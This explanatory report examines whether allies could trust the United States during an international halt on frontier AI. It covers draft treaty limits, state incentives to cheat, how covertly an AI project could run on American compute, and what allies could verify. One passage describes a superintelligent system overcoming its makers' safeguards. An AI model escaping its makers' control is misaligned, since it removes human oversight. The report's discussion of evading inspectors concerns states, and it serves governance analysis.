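# Would allies trust the United States to stop frontier AI development during a halt?

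## What is the worry, and what kind of halt would it arise in?

A halt to frontier AI development would be an agreement among states to stop work that makes the most capable AI systems more capable. It would include verification, meaning that other parties check that each member does what it promised. Frontier AI covers the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, such as OpenAI's Astra in 2026, and the work of building better ones. People could keep using existing systems. Advocates of a halt mostly want to prevent superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, at least until researchers know how to keep it under control.

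The worry is covert continuation, meaning frontier AI work that a member of the halt secretly carries on or tolerates. Suppose the United States were the coalition leader, meaning the state that proposes the halt, holds most of the restricted capability and organises the other members. Its allies would then depend on the country that has most of the leading AI companies and most of the world's AI computing power, and that is best placed to carry on without them. An ally that stopped while the United States did not would give up its place in the industry and still face the danger that had led it to join.

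No halt exists as of December 2026. President Trump opposes "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. By "superintelligence" he means AI in general, which the US government has called "Super Intelligence" since September 2026. VOA also quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, who was still urging her colleagues in November to pause advanced AI development. In lectures presented in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, argues that developers should probably slow down now.

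### What a halt would forbid and permit

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full draft of such an agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with fifteen articles and commentary. They work on the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff think that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. That view explains their strict limits, and governments that are less worried would probably bargain for looser ones.

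The limits are defined in terms of compute, the processing power of AI chips. Developers train a model by using thousands of chips to adjust its internal numbers, called weights, over a huge body of data. Running the finished model is called inference. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. Hardware is measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, which performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

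| Activity | Size | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training a model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring |
| Training a model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Keeping AI chips together or networked | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared facility |

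A declared facility is a data centre that a state has reported under the agreement and opened to monitoring. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s, the hardware threshold, would take about a week of efficient running to reach the lower training threshold of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach the ban in under three hours. The ban would therefore not physically stop a state with large data centres, and its effectiveness would depend entirely on other members knowing where the chips are and what they are being used for.

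The ceiling is lower than the compute companies had already used to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate that some 30 models had passed 10²⁵ by 2025, starting with GPT-4. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low to leave room for better algorithms. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that pace, three years of secret research would cut the requirement 27-fold, without any large training run that could reveal the work. They would therefore also restrict research on training methods that make general-purpose systems much more capable or much less expensive to build, on ways of training across scattered chips, and on better AI chips.

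The draft would leave much legal. Companies could keep selling access to existing models, and owners could keep their chips, though some would have to move them into a monitored building. Chip factories could keep producing under supervision. Researchers could continue to work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling. The draft also allows exceptions for things such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An exception can cover a training run above the 10²⁴ ceiling if the agreement's technical body oversees it.

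Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an opinion article by members of an interdisciplinary research group, describes a different design, a "hardwired pause". Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would make only chips for running approved ones, some with the model's weights built into the circuit. Operators would gradually retire the older chips. An ally would then mainly have to fear a hidden stock of old training chips, which would lose value as it aged. Under the MIRI draft, the capacity to cheat would remain for as long as the halt lasts, which its designers think could be decades.

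### Who would lead it

In the MIRI draft, the United States shares leadership with China. An Executive Council governs the agreement, and at first the two countries are its only members. The council acts by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. MIRI describes this as a bilateral agreement that other nations join later.

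An ally such as Japan or Germany would benefit from China watching American data centres, because China would have a strong motive to catch a violation and a seat on the council from which to act on it. The ally would have no seat of its own. It could ask for a surprise inspection of an American site, but the council would have to agree by consensus, so the United States could block it.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) explains why rivals would join a halt by comparing it to a defensive military coalition. The Western Allies fought beside the Soviet Union against the Axis, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan. The essay argues that this comparison fits better than the more usual one with nuclear nonproliferation, because nonproliferation keeps a dangerous technology out of the wrong hands, whereas the halt would deny it to everyone, including superpowers.

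The comparison helps explain why states might join a halt, but it is much less help in judging whether they would trust each other afterwards. The essay concedes that the threat is not external in the way a hostile state is, which matters a great deal for covert continuation. Britain had nothing to gain by secretly strengthening the German army, but a member of a halt that only half believes in the danger could see a great deal to gain from secretly building the forbidden system. MIRI itself describes a plausible case in which one of the two great powers is fairly convinced of the danger and the other has only enough doubt to give it pause. Wartime partners also planned for the peace while they were still fighting, and an ally might suspect Washington of using its research to prepare for the end of the halt.

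A halt could instead begin with the United States and its allies. The best-developed model for such allied leadership, *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024), proposes regulation and does not include a halt. Under it, the United States and its democratic allies would commit to regulate frontier AI at home against catastrophic risks, to share the benefits widely, especially with poorer states, and to keep non-members from undercutting the arrangement, mainly through controls on chips and cloud computing. The allies would have real influence, because Taiwan's TSMC made about 90 percent of advanced AI chips when O'Keefe wrote, and the Dutch firm ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. Members would write common standards into their own law. An international body would carry out inspections, members would review one another, and influential states would use their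 own intelligence and diplomacy to find and correct lapses. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of access to frontier hardware and software.

That penalty is easier to impose on a small member than on the country whose companies design the chips. O'Keefe recognized part of this difficulty, suggesting that allies might eventually want procedures to "check the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". He also wrote that his plan works best if private firms do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith.

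The idea of starting with allies came up again in September 2026, once more for something milder than a halt. AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* describes a proposal by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, for leading laboratories to coordinate on safety standards and the pace of progress. The United States and other democratic governments would help them and would also seek agreements with authoritarian governments.

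Allies would find it harder to trust the United States if the halt excluded China. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. An allied halt without China would add little time unless chip controls held China back. Washington would therefore have a lasting reason to keep a hedge. China would be the state most eager to expose that hedge, but it would have no inspectors in the United States, so allies would have to do any checking themselves.

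### Three forms of covert continuation

The simplest form of the worry is a secret state project, in which an agency or its contractor trains models on chips that the government never declared. Scher and colleagues treat this as a significant challenge for their draft. The draft would give each state 120 days to find and list the chip clusters on its territory, and a government that wanted to keep some hidden could undermine its own search.

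A government could tolerate forbidden work by companies without running a secret programme itself. Under the draft, a state must not permit forbidden training by anyone in its jurisdiction, and a domestic agency must penalise forbidden research. A government could formally meet both duties while understaffing the agency or deliberately not asking what a favoured laboratory's researchers were working on. O'Keefe warned of something similar, writing that states may be "tempted to be lenient toward their national champions".

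A member could also label forbidden research as military or safety work. The chips may sit in a declared facility, and other members may know that the project exists but not its real purpose. The MIRI draft leaves some room for this because it makes exceptions for safety evaluations, allows applied research, and gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites. The boundary between permitted and forbidden work is hard to draw even in good faith. To test whether a model can do AI research, evaluators have to get the best possible performance out of it, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a new prompting method could make an old model perform much better. The people doing such work might sincerely believe they were complying. Under the draft, China could veto any exception it distrusted. An alliance without China would lose that safeguard unless the allies got their own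 veto.

### Three doubts an ally may have

An ally could suspect any of these for different reasons. It might doubt American intentions and think that Washington had proposed the halt to stop others. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed for CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, said Chinese officials already see even a slowdown as an American effort "to assert its technological dominance".

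Or the ally might accept that the president means it but doubt his control over his own agencies and companies. Intelligence services and military contractors do classified work, and a company with much to gain may hide things from its own government as well as from foreign ones. O'Keefe thought that states might find it harder to regulate their own AI development than that of private firms.

The remaining doubt is how long the promise will last. The MIRI draft has no end date, but a member may leave on 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. A departing state must give up its large chip clusters or have them disabled, but an ally may well wonder who would make the United States comply. Cameras in a data centre can show an ally what the chips are doing now, but not what the next president will do. This doubt also strengthens the others,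 since a government that expects the halt to collapse has a reason to keep a research team in practice.

A mistaken suspicion that someone is running a covert project could do as much damage as a correct one. Scher and colleagues foresee leaders weighing the risk that such a project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

It is uncertain whether any ally holds this fear. Brief searches of the 2026 news found no allied government that had voiced it, and the distrust that officials express in public is mostly between Washington and Beijing. The nearest complaint from an allied country comes from a company. New England Public Media's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reports that Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Toronto firm Cohere, objected that a privately coordinated slowdown would "lock in the advantage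 of the small number of labs" already ahead. Frosst is worried about a slowdown that everyone observes, not one that Washington secretly breaks. The fear of American cheating is therefore an inference from what an allied government would have reason to ask. The silence is only weak evidence against it, because while no halt is on offer, an allied government has little reason to accuse its protector of planning to evade one.

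## Is the United States planning a government project to build advanced AI?

No American government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is publicly known as of early December 2026. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. However, a congressional commission called for such a project in November 2024 as the first of its recommendations, and an ally that suspected one existed could cite that recommendation.

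### What the Commission asked for

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission studies how trade and competition with China affect American national security. Its twelve members, drawn from both parties, voted unanimously for its *2024 Report to Congress*. The first of the report's 32 recommendations was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

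They named two steps for Congress. The first was to let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to provide the money. Congress usually grants money a year at a time, so a longer contract would give a company more reason to build very large facilities. The second was to direct the secretary of defense to give items that AI development needs a "DX" rating, the higher of two priority levels for defence orders. A supplier with a DX order for chips or electrical equipment must fill it before lower-rated military orders and ordinary commercial ones.

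The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" and added that such systems would outdo the sharpest human minds at every task. The second description comes close to what advocates of a halt mean by superintelligence, so the Commission was asking for roughly what a halt would forbid.

The recommendation is a few lines long and leaves most of the design open. It sets no budget or timetable and puts no agency in charge. The commissioners did not say whether the work would be secret. They gave allies no part in it, although elsewhere in the report, when discussing trade and investment policy, they called a US-led coalition of like-minded countries "an essential step" in responding to China.

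Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios in a 2025 interview that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He cited the Apollo programme alongside the Manhattan Project, since industry did much of the work in both. The two would look very different to an ally, because Apollo was public and the Manhattan Project was secret. When the interviewer raised the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken agreed that there were risks but said he would still rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese one.

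The Commission's mandate, set out with the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), is to monitor, investigate and recommend. It cannot fund a programme or order an agency to start one. Leland Miller, another commissioner, explained in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that the Commission deliberately looks at more distant concerns than most of Washington does. An ally can therefore infer from the unanimous vote that a bipartisan group of China specialists found the idea respectable, but not that any official had agreed to carry it out.

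Critics objected at the time that the commissioners had given little evidence of a Chinese race to AGI. The key findings on AI largely support this objection. The chapter that contains the recommendation, the USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), found that the United States led in AI models and total computing power. It described government-led and nominally private Chinese efforts to develop "advanced AI models", which falls short of a state drive for AGI. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) reports that people in Washington sometimes speak of a "race to AGI", while discussion in Beijing is less abstract and centres on economic and industrial uses.

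Kuiken told his fellow commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it had pulled ahead. His own argument therefore did not depend on a known Chinese project. The precaution is reasonable, but no finding about China could show it to be unnecessary.

### What the government has done

Before the Commission took up the idea, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had discussed it in "The Project", a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought it implausible that officials would leave superintelligence to a start-up. He thought the companies might work for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, rather than simply being nationalised, while the core researchers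 moved to a secure site. Under his plan, the closest allies would join through an arrangement like the wartime agreement that gave Britain a share in the atomic project, and a wider group would receive some of the benefits. This was one person's forecast, and the years it names have not yet arrived.

The federal measures that followed are more modest.

| Measure | Date | Role in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
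| Commission's recommendation | November 2024 | Would pay companies to build it; advice only |
| Genesis Mission | November 2025 | Builds AI for scientific research |
| Order on model previews | June 2026 | Tests companies' models |
| White House Accord | September 2026 | Companies promise to police themselves |
| Super Intelligence Force | October 2026 | Coordinates federal policy |

The Genesis Mission is the closest the United States has come to a government project to build advanced AI. President Trump's order of November 2025 compared the mission in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order directed the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and the government's scientific data in one platform. Researchers would use the platform to train models for science and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of experiments.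 The mission aims to speed up research in fields such as energy and materials, and the order does not set AGI as a goal.

An ally would still want to know about the programme during a halt, because it brings together government computers, staff who can train large models and a department that already runs nuclear weapons laboratories. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, much of the scientific work could continue, but the large computers would have to be in declared facilities, and inspectors would need to be able to confirm that a model for materials science was not a general-purpose one.

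The June 2026 order provides for the government to preview new models for testing, while companies continue to build them. Officials who examine the most capable systems early will learn a good deal about how to measure them, and that knowledge would be equally useful for policing a halt and for running a government project. The order's threshold is classified, so allies cannot see where Washington has set it.

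In September 2026 Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, including one from Dario Amodei of Anthropic. At the end of that month he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It does not commit the government to build or buy anything, or the companies to stop anything.

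The "Super Intelligence" in its name is the government's new term for AI in general, which Trump made official by an order the same day, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). A programme with that label may therefore involve any kind of AI, including a chatbot that answers tax questions.

The same caution applies to the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. The known facts suggest that it is a policy committee, though an ally could easily suspect a secret laboratory because of its name and because Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* lists the other members as the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, and the head of the federal personnel office. Trump told the Force to coordinate the government's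 work so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that the Force will not function as an AI research laboratory.

The Force has 120 days to report on risks, opportunities and the federal government's role, which puts the deadline around 1 February 2027. It does not appear to have published anything by early December. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high", which is better evidence of the administration's outlook than the committee's duties are. The report could recommend a larger government role in development, and allies should check whether it does.

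The Commission seems to have stopped calling for an AGI project, at least in public. The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* puts a new agency for sanctions and export controls at the top of the 2025 list. It also describes a "Quantum First" goal for 2030, but no AGI project. One of the ten priorities was in a classified annex and concerned the race with China in advanced technologies, including AI. Allies without access to the annex cannot tell whether it renews the call for an AGI project or contains something quite different, such as advice on protecting laboratories from spies.

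The November 2026 report contains 30 recommendations. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language summary, describes proposals for security reviews of Chinese AI models in sensitive American uses, and for a rule that exporters of advanced chips to China certify that the sales do not use up capacity America needs. The summary does not mention an AGI project, but it does not cover all 30 recommendations. Kuiken is now the Commission's vice chair, so if the idea was dropped, it was not for lack of a senior advocate. The reported findings also do not clearly support a crash programme. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, the commissioners judged that China still has significantly less computing power available, mainly because of American export controls.

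Others in Congress are asking instead for cheaper American products. In a joint report published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put its first group of recommendations under the heading "Build the American Alternative", meaning an alternative to Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The committee found that American firms had no competing model at the price customers wanted. A government that supported such products would be helping to publish AI models rather than hide them.

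Congress would have to fund any open project like the Commission's, and the Congress that takes office in January 2027 seems more interested in supervising AI companies than in funding one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in November and have promised investigations. A bill now being revised would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. A new cross-party caucus wants to limit the dangers of AI without giving up American leadership. A project is still possible, since many Democrats also want to stay ahead of China, but a large one would be harder to start unnoticed.

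### Would a project serve American interests?

Whether a government project would tempt Washington depends partly on whether it makes sense on its own terms. Aschenbrenner argued first that private laboratories could not keep the methods and weights of a superintelligent system from Chinese spies, and that only the government could provide the necessary security. He also wanted a proper chain of command over something he expected to be decisive in war. A well-protected lead would also give the people in charge time for safety work at the most dangerous stage, instead of racing to the end. Kuiken makes the same case more briefly, preferring American to Chinese control.

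Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman replied to this line of thinking in *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper that appeared within months of the Commission's report. For the sake of argument, they accept what supporters of a race believe, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and act rationally, and then examine what else follows from those assumptions.

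If the advantage is decisive, a rival that sees itself losing has a strong reason to sabotage the project, or even attack, before the race is over. The project would thus raise the chance of the great-power war it was supposed to win or prevent. A system that could overcome another state's armed forces might well overcome its makers' safeguards too, and a race gives the makers less time to test those safeguards. Even a controlled system would give a very small group in the American government power that courts, elections and Congress might be unable to check, so winning the race could destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

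The paper is most persuasive on loss of control, because that argument does not depend on predicting how Beijing would react. The argument about war is weaker because it depends on a rival recognising the threat in time and believing it can still respond. Chinese leaders who see AI mainly as a tool for industry, as RAND's account suggests, might not react until it was too late. A supporter of the project could also answer that a long lead leaves time for safety. But the lead would have to be large and secure, and the people most eager for a project usually justify it by saying that China is close behind.

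Katzke and Futerman conclude that cooperation would serve the United States better, and that the great powers face a trust dilemma, in which each side does best if both hold back but would rather race than be the only one to stop. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does best by cheating while the other keeps its word.

The distinction matters a great deal for covert continuation. To see why, suppose, with made-up numbers, that a halt everyone keeps is worth 3 to the United States, an open or hidden race is worth 1, and stopping while a rival secretly continues is worth 0. If Washington believes the rival will comply with probability *p*, keeping the promise is worth 3*p* on average.

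Washington might value successful cheating at 2, less than a mutual halt, because superintelligence is dangerous even to its owner. Cheating would then be worth an average of 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Keeping the promise, worth 3*p*, would be better whenever *p* is above one half. If Washington instead values successful cheating at 4, the average rises to 3*p* + 1, which is higher than 3*p* however likely the rival is to keep its promise.

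An American government that fully accepted Katzke and Futerman's argument would still cheat if it thought China was likely to cheat. A government that thought it could control superintelligence would want to cheat even if it trusted China completely, and only the risk of being caught would deter it. Allies would need to know which kind of government they faced. In the first case, good inspection of China would do as much to stop the United States from cheating as inspection of the United States itself.

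### Does ambition in a race predict cheating in a halt?

An ally that reasons from the Commission's recommendation to a secret American project has to take several steps, and they are not equally strong.

The Commission's recommendation is weak evidence that the government is planning a project. Two years after the vote, the measures officials have announced are for testing models, coordinating agencies or applying AI to science. The administration clearly wants American companies to stay ahead, but so far it has mostly left AI development to them. An ally might fairly reply that a real project would be secret, so its absence from the news proves little. But a secret project would not need an advisory commission to call for it, so the recommendation would not support the ally's case either.

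What people want during a race is also an unreliable guide to what they would do after an agreement to end it. A US government that led a halt would have rejected the view that Trump, Clayton and the Commission have expressed. Trump's refusal to slow down is good evidence that he would not propose a halt, but much weaker evidence that a president who did propose one would be lying. A government that planned to cheat would have found it useful to sound agreeable in September 2026, but Washington openly declined to make the promise.

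But a president's change of mind would not change the minds of the officials, contractors and advisers who had spent years trying to be first, and most of them would still be there. Public ambition is therefore more relevant to whether a president could control the government, and whether the next president would keep the promise, than to whether the president who made it was sincere. The Commission's unanimity is relevant because it shows that support for an AGI race has not been limited to one party.

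Kuiken and Clayton both justify moving fast by the danger of coming second. That argument would be much weaker if inspectors could confirm that China had stopped. If China did not join the halt, the officials who now argue for a race could use nearly the same argument for a secret reserve.

Kuiken's warning about surprise is the hardest part for an ally to dismiss, because it would still apply in a halt that included China. If American officials believe that their intelligence agencies might miss a Chinese breakthrough, they will not be fully reassured when those agencies report that China is complying. Even people who wanted the halt to succeed might then think it prudent to keep a small team working just in case. An ally would have reason to worry about this if it believed that American officials would be as cautious about China during a halt as they were in 2024, even if it did not believe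 that Washington was plotting to dominate the world.

Such a reserve would not look much like the project the Commission described. Multiyear contracts with the largest AI companies need appropriations, and a DX rating works only if suppliers across the economy know they must obey it. Both methods are hard to hide, so a government that was breaking its word would have to give them up or use them under the cover of permitted work such as the Genesis Mission. It would probably have to settle for a smaller, slower project using chips and people it already had.

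## How large a secret project could American computing power support, and could allies find it?

A secret project limited to existing chips could still be very large, because the United States has so many. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI compute supplied worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips it makes itself. One percent of the American share would be enough for a serious frontier project, and allies would struggle to notice it was missing.

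### Whose chips are they?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware and models, bases its 72 percent figure on where the chips are located. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a news report from Taiwan, explains that Epoch relied mainly on customs records. These records are unusually informative for AI chips because nearly all advanced ones go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Epoch updated the database on 12 November 2026. A TIME essay later that month, which Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026) summarised, still used the 72 and 10 percent figures, leaving 18 percent for all other countries combined. However, the American share is rising. 何 reports that the United States accounted for 78 percent of the compute added in the first half of 2026.

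Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. This figure counts chips by owner rather than location, so it includes those the companies keep in Europe and Asia. It leaves out other American owners, such as Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, so American firms must own more than 71 percent in total. Some of their chips are in allied countries, which could send their own inspectors to those sites.

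Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. For example, SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 data centre, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. The user may also be in a different country from the chips. NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order* cites a report that the Chinese company ByteDance was using 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud partner. So an ally could in principle host part of a covert American project without knowing it.

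There seems to be no reliable public count of the chips the US government controls. The Department of Energy publicises the supercomputers at its national laboratories, but intelligence agencies have good reason not to publish what they own. Epoch AI estimates who owns chips from company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports, so it could easily miss a classified purchase through a contractor. The government probably has far fewer chips than the big cloud companies, but this is only moderately reassuring, because it could rent chips as AI developers do, or obtain them under a defence contract. The total number of chips in the country is therefore a better guide to what a secret project could use than the number the government holds.

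ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites Epoch AI's estimate that the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025. The total is now much higher. Epoch estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million were added that year, roughly 5 million of them in the first half. Quarterly additions have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch. At that rate, the first half of 2026 would have added another 13 million, bringing the total to a little over 30 million. A separate Epoch estimate, reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), is that the world's AI compute grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, which leads to almost the same total.

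Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips on delivery, so its total includes some that were not yet installed. Most of its individual estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The examples below use the older total of 20 million, which makes them conservative.

### What one percent could do

If the United States holds 70 percent of 20 million H100-equivalents, it has 14 million, and one percent of its fleet is 140,000. Suppose a secret project gets 100,000 of them. An H100's 10¹⁵ operations a second is its speed on paper. In training the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so 40 percent of the rated speed is a reasonable assumption. The project's speed is then:

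100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second

At that speed, the project would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft, in about 7 hours. It would reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times that ceiling, in about 145 days.

Both times could be shorter. Epoch's researchers compare chips by their 8-bit speed, which is about twice the 16-bit speed assumed here, and believe that leading laboratories now train widely in 8-bit formats. A project with one percent of the American fleet of mid-2026 would also have over 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough to finish the larger run in a little over two months even at the 16-bit speed.

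How serious a violation this would be depends on the agreement. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. Four of the proposals limit training compute. The MIRI draft sets the lowest limit, another sets it at 10²⁵ FLOP, and the other two set it at 10²⁷. The project's 100,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so a cheat would need either more chips or to go undetected for a long time. A high limit is therefore easier to police, but it would also permit much of the training that a halt is supposed to stop.

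The same calculation gives a very different result for an ally. NDTV puts the European Union's share of world AI compute at under 5 percent, and a Hindi explainer from the news outlet ABP Live puts India's at 1.6 percent. India is an American partner, not a treaty ally, but its share gives an idea of the scale for a single large country.

| | Share of 20 million | One percent of its fleet | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Part of its fleet needed to match 140,000 |
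|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 70% | 140,000 | 5 hours | 103 days | 1% |
| European Union | 5% at most | 10,000 | 3 days | 4 years | 14% |
| India | 1.6% | 3,200 | 9 days | 12 years | 44% |

Any of the three could exceed the MIRI draft's ceiling within days, but only the United States could carry out a very large run on a small enough share of its chips to pass for ordinary spare capacity. If a European government diverted 14 percent of the continent's AI chips, it would cause shortages, and people would ask where the chips had gone. Individual allies would probably find it even harder to hide a run that size, since *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes Britain, Germany and Japan as marginal in the field. It would therefore be much easier for Washington to confirm its allies' compliance than for them to confirm American compliance.

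### Research on algorithms needs far fewer chips

The worked example concerns a large training run, but much of the research that makes such runs more productive happens at a small scale. A researcher with an idea for a better training method usually trains two small models on the same data, one with the old method and one with the new, and compares how quickly their errors fall. She repeats the test at several sizes and extends the trend to estimate what a full-sized model would gain. Most ideas fail, and a small test can show this with little computing power.

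A laboratory with 1,000 H100s, a hundredth the size of the project above, could complete a run of 10²² FLOP in about 7 hours at 40 percent utilisation, or more than 1,200 such runs in a year. That is the largest run that the MIRI draft would permit without advance approval. The draft would forbid the research itself, but someone who could see only how much computing each experiment used could not tell it from a permitted run.

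The results could then make a modest cluster much more dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. If that continued, a model that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 2 × 10²⁵ after three years. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would need four years to train it with today's methods, but under two months with the later ones.

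A secret team would probably not keep up that pace. The threefold figure comes from a period in which thousands of researchers shared ideas and had fast-growing computing fleets to test them on. Some methods also work well in small models but fail in large ones, so the team would eventually need a bigger run to find out which of its improvements worked at scale. Even a third of the usual progress would still matter in a halt that lasted decades, and the hardware would give outsiders very little to look for. They would learn more by tracking where the researchers had gone. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only the two that Aaron Scher of MIRI helped write include monitoring where AI researchers work.

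### What could allies find without American consent?

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assessed how practical different verification methods would be against a well-resourced state. They thought inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately, if the host let them in. Chips that report their own location would need better protection against tampering. Judging what a chip is doing from outward signs such as power consumption would probably be difficult. They expected interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, and noted that both have strong precedents. Most of the other methods would need years of development.

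They concluded that states could probably verify many kinds of agreement even at short notice, given strong political will and "some participation from monitored countries". An ally that tried to check on the United States without its consent would lack that participation, and so could not use most of the methods they considered promising.

The chip supply chain is the best starting point for such an ally. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites, so no single building has to be large. The supply chain is also narrow. TSMC both makes and packages the processors, and only three companies, two of them South Korean, make the special memory. This already lets outsiders estimate production. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* gives quarterly figures for the processor wafers,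 packaging and memory that each leading chip designer used. Allied governments could make much better estimates if they obtained the manufacturers' own records.

An ally could learn from production records how many chips exist and which company bought them, but rarely where they ended up. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to an owner. (They call them chips, but the matching total in ChinaTalk is in H100-equivalents.) Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in China, and the rest belonged to smaller companies or to owners Epoch could not identify. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would narrow the unexplained part to about a million worldwide. Epoch also compiled a catalogue of large data centres from permits, company documents and satellite images, but it accounts for only 15 percent of the total. Epoch was looking only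 for the largest and most visible sites, so a determined government could raise that percentage considerably.

Chip smuggling to China gives some idea of how wrong an outside count can be. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The mismatch suggests irregular trade but doesn't show where the chips ended up. Epoch estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025. The gap between those two figures is about thirteen times the size of the secret project in the worked example, even though analysts had strong reasons to get the number right and the American government was prosecuting smugglers. The comparison is imperfect, since smugglers falsify paperwork and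 a buyer in the United States would have no need to. But that difference should hardly reassure an ally, because a legal delivery to a trusted American company would raise no suspicion.

Satellite images are the other main source. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellites as the only physical method a state can use entirely on its own. Aircraft would need permission to enter American airspace, and electricity records would have to come from American utilities. The table below shows their judgements on facilities of different sizes, alongside how much training each could do at 40 percent utilisation.

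| Facility, in H100-equivalents | Power | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Could outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 145 days | Very probably, though a hidden one is possible |
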